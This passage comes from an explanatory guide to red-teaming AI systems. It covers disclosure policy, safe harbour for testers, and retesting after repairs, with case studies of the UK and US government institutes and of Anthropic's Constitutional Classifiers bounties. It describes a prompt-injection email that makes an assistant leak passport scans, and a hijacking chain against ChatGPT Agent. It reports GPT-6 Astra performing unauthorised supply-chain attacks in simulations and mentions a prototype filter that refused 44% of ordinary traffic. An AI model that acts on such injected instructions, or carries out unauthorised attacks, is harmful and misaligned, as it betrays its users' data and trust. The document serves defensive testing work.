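Early publication lets users protect themselves. Someone who knows about the airline email can move a passport scan out of the assistant's reach that day. It also helps people choose safer products and puts pressure on developers. Longpre and colleagues cite research on software which found that disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches. Without publication, users may never hear of a flaw, as when three companies paid Aonan Guan for reports but issued no advisories.

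The main argument against early publication is that attackers can read it too. If the lab published the email today, attackers could use it against all ten assistants until the developers repaired them. This objection is weaker if publication gives attackers little help. For example, a report that an assistant gives bad mental health advice could warn users without helping anyone exploit them. Waiting also achieves less if the problem has no known solution, because the developer couldn't fix it during the delay.

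**A fixed delay** before disclosure gives the developer time to fix the flaw and a reason to hurry. For security vulnerabilities in public systems, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days after notifying the developer before disclosing them, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. This limit is slightly longer than the eight weeks in the example. If the flaw may affect other systems, Transluce may also tell their developers and the companies that host them.

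Transluce may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat testers well. But if Transluce published a dangerous attack without warning, the developer's users would bear much of the risk, even though they had no say in how the developer treated researchers.

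**Permanent secrecy** makes most sense for information that would mainly help attackers, such as detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. The case is stronger if the flaw is in an open model, since attackers could exploit it in copies the developer couldn't repair. Testers may also keep some attacks private so they can check a repair. If the lab published all its versions of the airline email, a developer could block exactly those and appear to have solved the problem. The organisers of the 2025 contest keep their attack collection private partly for this reason.

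Secrecy makes findings harder to check, and a developer can misuse it to hide an embarrassing flaw. A tester can reduce both problems by publishing how often an attack worked and what kind of method it used while withholding its text. Dziemian and colleagues did this for their most reusable templates. The tester could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the attack, as a developer can for a planted flaw. But even a general description may help a skilled attacker, so the tester has to decide how much detail readers need.

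Developers sometimes publish their own failures. These disclosures can reveal problems that outsiders had no way to find, but the developer chooses which ones to release. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that in September OpenAI also began introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues.

For the airline email, the lab could warn the ten developers today and publish a general warning to users after 60 days. If hostile users start sending the email before then, the lab should warn the public immediately, because secrecy no longer prevents the attack. The lab could release the email's exact text once all ten developers have repaired their assistants, if researchers need it.

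### Safe harbour for AI research

The threat of a ban can keep testers from reporting flaws, as Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). For instance, a researcher who shows that a chatbot is racist may not have found a security flaw. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing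 their accounts.

HackerOne (2026) introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and promise not to take legal action over that testing. They also promise to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary, so testers have to check whether each company has adopted it.

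Good faith can also be hard to define. In its safe harbour for security research, HackerOne excludes extortion and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common security research practice. This works better for software, where such practice is well established, than for AI, where researchers are still working out whom to tell about a flaw.

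Johnson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their research programmes. Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to coordinate the timing. It also forbids them to tell third parties or the public about a vulnerability without notice from the company. Read literally, this would stop the lab from warning other developers about an attack it had found on Claude until Anthropic responded. That restriction makes sense for a bug in Anthropic's website, but not for an attack that also works on other companies' products.

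Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, reviewed ten measures on advanced AI, four of which had become law, from seven US states. None of them gives a safe harbour to good-faith security research that uses an advanced AI model, although they don't make researchers liable for anything.

Disclose.io thinks these measures could indirectly make testing harder. Many testers use AI models to help look for flaws. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to make its models refuse requests that look like hacking, even from people with permission to test a system. The measures mostly concern disasters with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any authorised test would cause. But developers may comply by restricting any ability that could contribute to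 such a disaster. Disclose.io presents this effect as an inference, and notes that AI companies were already refusing such requests before the bills.

Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds its authorisation. An authorised test therefore isn't a cyberattack under that law, although a developer may still treat it as misuse.

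An organiser can protect its own testers without waiting for better laws. The company with the email assistant could offer a safe harbour that covers testing for harmful behaviour as well as security flaws. It could also let testers warn other affected developers without asking permission. It can't make promises on behalf of the company that supplies the underlying model, so it should get that company's agreement before testing starts.

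## Repairing the system and testing it again

Once the company knows that an airline email can be used to extract passport scans, it will change the assistant. The testers' results will then describe a system that nobody uses any more. Hostile users will also stop using the airline email and look for another attack.

Attackers and the developer are in what game theorists call a repeated game, where the same players keep meeting and each can base its next move on what happened before. Suppose attackers need four weeks on average to find an attack that works, and the developer then needs one week to notice and repair the flaw. If this cycle continues, attackers have a working attack one week in five. Halving the repair time or doubling the time needed to find an attack would cut that to one week in nine. A repair can therefore be worth making even if attackers will eventually get round it.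 But the repair time includes the time before the developer notices the flaw, which could be months if the attackers are quiet.

### The procedure

1. **Freeze the version.** The organiser records the model, filters, standing instructions, tools and account rules, and nobody changes them until the retest ends. Testers should reach the system the way users will.
2. **Repair the cause.** Making the assistant ask the user before it sends any document would stop the calendar invitation as well as the airline email.
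3. **Rerun the old attacks**, several times each, because an attack that fails once may still work one time in ten.
4. **Check harmless requests.** Real airlines send emails about passports, and the assistant still has to deal with them.
5. **Bring in fresh testers.** People who have not seen the earlier findings are more likely to try something that the developer didn't prepare for.

Fixing the underlying cause of a flaw can be a large job. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that government testers found. The company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of flaw instead of blocking only that attack.

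Each repair should also add a permanent test. When outside testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI built an evaluation that detects any departure from the approved voices, as Ahmad and colleagues describe. The company can run it on every later version.

### Why old attacks flatter a repair

Suppose testers send the assistant 1,000 different emails, each with a 5% chance of working, and about 50 work. Even if the developer changes nothing, only two or three of those 50 will work again when resent, and the developer could claim to have blocked 95% of known attacks. Many attacks from the 2026 prompt injection contest likewise failed on a second try, so testers should use new attempts to measure each attack's success rate both before and after the repair.

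The developer has also seen the old attacks and may have trained against them. CAISI argues that security tests must keep changing because models are increasingly robust to known, fixed attacks.

The tester gives the developer most of its attacks and keeps the rest private to check the repair. If the repaired system blocks 29 of the 30 attack emails the developer was given but only four of the ten kept private, it has mostly learned to recognise those 30.

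The private attacks need to differ from the others in more than wording. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested one of Anthropic's filters only on attacks from people whose work had never been used to train it. This is stricter than setting aside attacks at random, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

A small set of private attacks provides only weak evidence that a repair worked. If none of ten private attacks succeeds after the repair, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 attacks, the limit is about 10%. Private attacks also become less useful once the developer learns which ones succeeded, because it will repair those too. Withholding a flaw leaves users exposed to it, so a tester should report every flaw and hold back only some variations of the attack.

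### OpenAI and the government institutes

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two collaborations in which the company repaired flaws that government testers had found.

In July 2025, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on websites for its user. Early access had helped CAISI understand the design before it tested the released version. It found two security vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent, and the whole sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

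The repair was probably quick partly because the flaws were ordinary software vulnerabilities, which are easier to fix than prompt injection. The case also shows a risk in triage, because a developer that had received a report of either vulnerability alone might have given it the lowest priority.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it:

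- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- tests with some protections, including account bans, switched off

UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports, and its repairs included changes to the product and to how it enforced its policies, and further training for its classifiers. Some flaws in the product's configuration let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the classifiers separately would have missed these flaws.

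According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that it would probably detect and eventually ban a hostile user who tried the same thing. This is plausible, but the testers didn't measure it because they worked with bans switched off. An attacker with thousands of accounts might also raise only a few flags on each.

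The evidence for the improvement comes mainly from the company that made the repairs. UK AISI's statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that the institute had non-public access but gives no results and refers readers to the companies' accounts.

Later rounds went less smoothly. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented UK AISI from verifying the final set-up. OpenAI also reports that the final set-up blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside campaigns. Rerunning old attacks can't replace the fresh test that UK AISI was unable to complete.

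UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, September 2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. A new model can therefore be worse than its predecessors in some respect, so old tests are worth repeating even when nobody has reported a new flaw. The testers had turned off the cyber classifiers, so they measured what the model attempts rather than what the deployed system would allow.

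### Three tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more figures than most developers about its Constitutional Classifiers and their successors. These safeguards screen what users send and what the model writes. The company lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in a "constitution", has a model write examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them. In every test, people looked for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions, for example about chemical weapons.

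*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month, invitation-only bounty programme with rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, though the true figure could be between about 3,200 and 7,400. They submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000 in total.

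No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. One appeared to, but Anthropic traced the result to a deployment error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Such an error is as bad for users as a weak classifier, so it belongs in the results. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impossible to sell. A system that refuses so many requests should be hard to jailbreak.

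**The public demonstration.** By February 2025, Anthropic had an updated version of its classifiers that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without them and added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic measured the rise in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounted to about 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. In automated tests, this version blocked over 95% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts.

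Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, so a five-day test would have found no one who had succeeded. Four participants did so in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one, and Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

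Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so everyone attacked the same version. In ordinary use, Anthropic could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers. The participants could also use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out.

The public may have done better than the invited experts, or Anthropic may have weakened the system when it cut refusals. The questions and the feedback had also changed, so comparing the two tests can't separate these explanations.

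**Later versions**

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems that testers attacked for maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. They count an attack as a high-risk flaw if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost of safeguards, relative to older design |
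|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version, whose first stage reads the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is clear. Anthropic puts the final version's extra computing at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

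The fall in flaws is less certain. If the final version were as weak as the one before it, testers would find an average of 1.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, and one or none nearly half the time. The three newer systems together had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the older design, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 20. So the newer designs are probably better than the old one, but there is little evidence that the final version is the best of them.

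Even this calculation treats every attempt as independent. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions and cutting the rewards for less general attacks, which may have discouraged people from reporting them.

New testers are most useful when the existing ones have stopped finding anything. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is encouraging, but the bounty on the previous version hadn't turned one up either, and experts outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks in it, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

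Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the later comparison, so most of the drop seems to come from better calibration or a different way of measuring. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two before it. An average over all traffic can hide a larger problem for particular users. Sharma and colleagues found that the updated classifiers raised wrongful refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, so a retest should include plenty of harmless requests close to the forbidden subject.

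### What the final report must state

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer might disclose which versions people tested and when, what they tested for, who they were, and some examples that influenced its decisions. An outsider needs more than this to judge the result. For the email assistant, with invented figures, a useful report would include:

| Item | Example | What a reader could get wrong without it |
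|---|---|---|
| Versions | Testing began on version 3.1; version 3.2, with the repair, is now in use | That the results describe the current product |
| Access | Two firms saw the filter scores; account bans were off | How hard the attacks would be for an outsider |
| Effort | 14 people, 900 hours, 22,000 attempts, fixed fees | Whether few findings mean few flaws or little work |
| Unsuccessful attempts | 21,800 attempts failed, including all 3,000 through the booking tools | Which parts the testers examined and found sound |
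| Judging | A program checked each leak; people reread 200 verdicts and changed six | What counted as a success |
| Open flaws | Two remain, one of them serious; repair due in March | That the developer has repaired everything |
| Approval | The developer removed one paragraph; the testers approved the rest | Whose conclusions these are |

Developers are most likely to leave out unfixed flaws and unsuccessful attacks, which look like wasted work. Without a record of the unsuccessful attacks, nobody can calculate a success rate or tell a sound component from an untested one. OpenAI's 2025 account of its work with the institutes describes access in detail but doesn't state how many attacks UK AISI tried or which flaws remained. Cunningham and colleagues give attempts, flaws and refusal rates for every system, and they disclose the universal jailbreaks found outside the bounty, though only in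 a footnote. They all work at Anthropic, so readers have to trust the company's count.

For open flaws, the report can give the number, severity and expected repair date while leaving out the method. It should also list any repair that nobody outside the company has retested, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5.

The report should end by listing the changes that would make it out of date. For the email assistant, these might be a new underlying model, a new tool such as bill payment, or a looser filter. After any of these changes, the company would need to freeze the new version and test again.
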